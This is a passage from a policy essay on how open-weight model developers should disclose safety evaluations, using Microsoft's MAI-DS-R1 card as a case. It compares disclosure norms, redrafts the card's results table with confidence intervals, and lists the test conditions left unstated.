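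Chae and colleagues reply that people who build on open weights have the expertise to use the information, but their own finding about downloads does little to support this. A better reply is that a few careful readers can inform everyone else. Perplexity claimed that its training had not harmed R1's reasoning, but anyone who looked at Microsoft's table could see the drop in Chinese mathematics. The norm can require small developers to include an entry without requiring them to run a test. Writing "not tested" takes no effort and is still informative. Chae and colleagues also accept that a template should be short, which limits both the work and the crowding out.

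Hiding an open-weight model's dangerous-capability score mostly keeps it from people who lack the time or skill to run a public test on the files. This weakens the objection that publishing scores might help criminals choose which model to download, though secrecy could offer some protection for a closed model. Ren and colleagues' WMDP result weakens the objection further, because an attacker could get nearly the same ranking from ordinary capability scores. The objection is much stronger for details, such as which step of a laboratory procedure a model explains well. Developers should withhold those from the public and show them to an independent body. If even the overall score is too dangerous to publish, the developer shouldn't release the weights.

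Countries also disagree about what is safe, though far less about nerve agents than about Tiananmen Square. In its card, Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1's answers about Chinese politics could conflict with local laws, and leaves compliance to whoever runs the model. A table of results can't settle that disagreement, but both sides can use it. For example, a regulator in Beijing and a newspaper in Berlin could draw opposite conclusions from a row that reads "answered 99.3% of questions on blocked topics".

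Self-reports and independent tests are both necessary. Outsiders who start testing after the release can't help the people who download a model on the first day, but developers have an interest in good results, so others need to be able to check their reports. Chae and colleagues expect selective reporting to become harder when a model's card, use policy and licence have to agree with one another, but three documents by the same company can agree and all be wrong. Open weights provide a better safeguard. If the developer states its test conditions, anyone with enough processors can repeat the test, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's GPQA result. A developer's report is therefore most useful when it makes the independent test easy to run.

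### Four rival norms

Each of the main proposals would have changed Microsoft's card in a different way:

| Norm | What it would have added for MAI-DS-R1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full tables with shared comparators | over-refusal rates and margins of error for all three models | as much work for a harmless model as for a dangerous one |
| Disclosure scaled to risk | dangerous-capability and tampering tests, if the model was above the threshold | somebody has to set the threshold |
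| Provenance before benchmarks | the names of the internal models that helped write the training answers | little information about how the model behaves |
| Reliance on outside evaluators | nothing on the day of release | late results, and none for most models |

Disclosure requirements can scale with risk even before a developer has run the tests that measure that risk. Chae and colleagues suggest tying the requirements to training compute, benchmark performance or the scale of use. For retrained models, benchmark performance is a better trigger than compute. Capability and hazardous knowledge are closely related in Ren and colleagues' data, so a developer can use scores it already has to decide when to run the more expensive tests. Paskov and colleagues also want evaluation to be proportional.

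The source of a model's training data can raise questions that scores don't. Microsoft states in its Azure card that R1 wrote the reasoning and final answers for both training sets, including the safety examples. Hassan and colleagues also credit Microsoft's internal models. If R1 wrote the refusals, MAI-DS-R1 learned to refuse from a model that complied with 44.1% of harmful requests, so the quality of Microsoft's filtering would be very important.

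The most defensible norm combines parts of all four. Every developer that publishes capability comparisons should add a short, fixed set of safety rows for the same models, and should choose those rows before anyone sees the results. The set should cover harmful requests, over-refusal and jailbreaks, plus blocked topics for any model with a history of political refusals. A model with high capability scores should also have rows for dangerous capabilities and tampering. The developer should name the models that shaped the new one and describe the test conditions in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the work.

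### The MAI-DS-R1 table, redrafted

The table below applies that norm to Microsoft's published results. The brackets contain 95% intervals, which Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically omit. They come from Wilson's formula,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the score, *n* is the number of questions and *z* = 1.96. Unlike the usual formula, it doesn't give a margin of zero when a model produces no harmful answers. Three capability rows stand in for the full 21.

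| Result (%) | Questions | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability (higher is better)* | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 73.3 (56–86) | 73.3 (56–86) | 73.3 (56–86) |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 250 | 88.0 (83–91) | 79.6 (74–84) | 90.0 (86–93) |
| Finishing a partial program | not stated | 26.0 | 20.0 | 54.0 |
| *Political questions that R1 blocks* | | | | |
| Answered | 3,300 | 30.7 (26–36) | 99.1 (97–100) | 99.3 (98–100) |
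| Answered, by language | 3,300 | not published | not published | not published |
| Factually wrong answers | | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| *Harmful requests, as released (lower is safer)* | | | | |
| All except copyright | 240 | 33.8 (28–40) | 37.9 (32–44) | 19.2 (15–25) |
| – of which cybercrime | 52 | 51.9 (39–65) | 50.0 (37–63) | 38.5 (26–52) |
| – of which chemical and biological | 42 | 35.7 (23–51) | 42.9 (29–58) | 14.3 (7–28) |
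| Copyright | 80 | 75.0 (65–83) | 78.7 (69–86) | 26.3 (18–37) |
| Harmful content in the reasoning | 320 | 39.4 (31–48) | 32.5 (12–53) | 13.4 (10–18) |
| With jailbreaks | | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Harmless requests refused | | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| *Dangerous capabilities* | | | | |
| Biology, chemistry and hacking, without refusals | | not tested | not tested | not tested |
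| The same, after further training by an attacker | | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Here, "not tested" means there is no sign of a result in Microsoft's published documents. Only Microsoft knows whether the label is accurate. The intervals for answered political questions assume about 300 separate questions, each asked in 11 languages, and would be narrower if all 3,300 were independent. For harmful reasoning, the brackets for R1 and R1 1776 show how much the unreadable responses could change the rate.

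These conditions belong directly under the results:

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original model | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Models that wrote training answers | R1 and unnamed Microsoft models |
| Precision of the weights tested | not stated |
| System prompt and sampling settings | not stated |
| Attempts per safety prompt | not stated |
| Language of the harmful requests | not stated |
| Judge for political questions | an internal Microsoft model, for relevance only |
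| Judge for harmful requests | a public classifier, not named |
| External filters | not stated |

The judge needs an entry because Desai and colleagues found that sharing a language-model judge was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than sharing a subject. The norm also calls for a comparator that isn't derived from R1, because someone choosing a model in April 2025 had other options. Microsoft published no results for such a model, so that column would have been empty.

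Hassan and colleagues claim that MAI-DS-R1 beats both other models in nearly all categories of harm. The scores agree, but some are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. In cybercrime, for example, the intervals for all three models overlap heavily. If Microsoft published the individual verdicts without the harmful text, readers could compare the models more precisely, question by question.

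The redraft has no overall safety score because any average depends on how much weight each kind of request gets. Copyright requests make up a quarter of Microsoft's test, but probably a different share of what people ask. For each kind of request, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind is in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, this gives (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 = 0.0090 for sexual content and (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 = 0.0015 for violence and extremism. Their paper prints 0.0012 and 0.0115, which don't follow from the formula and reverse the ranking of the two categories. The method is sensible for a company that can see its own traffic, but nobody knows what people ask their private copies of MAI-DS-R1.

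Microsoft already had the three models running in April 2025 and could have filled some of the gaps with tests released by 2024. XSTest and OR-Bench measure refusals of harmless requests, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
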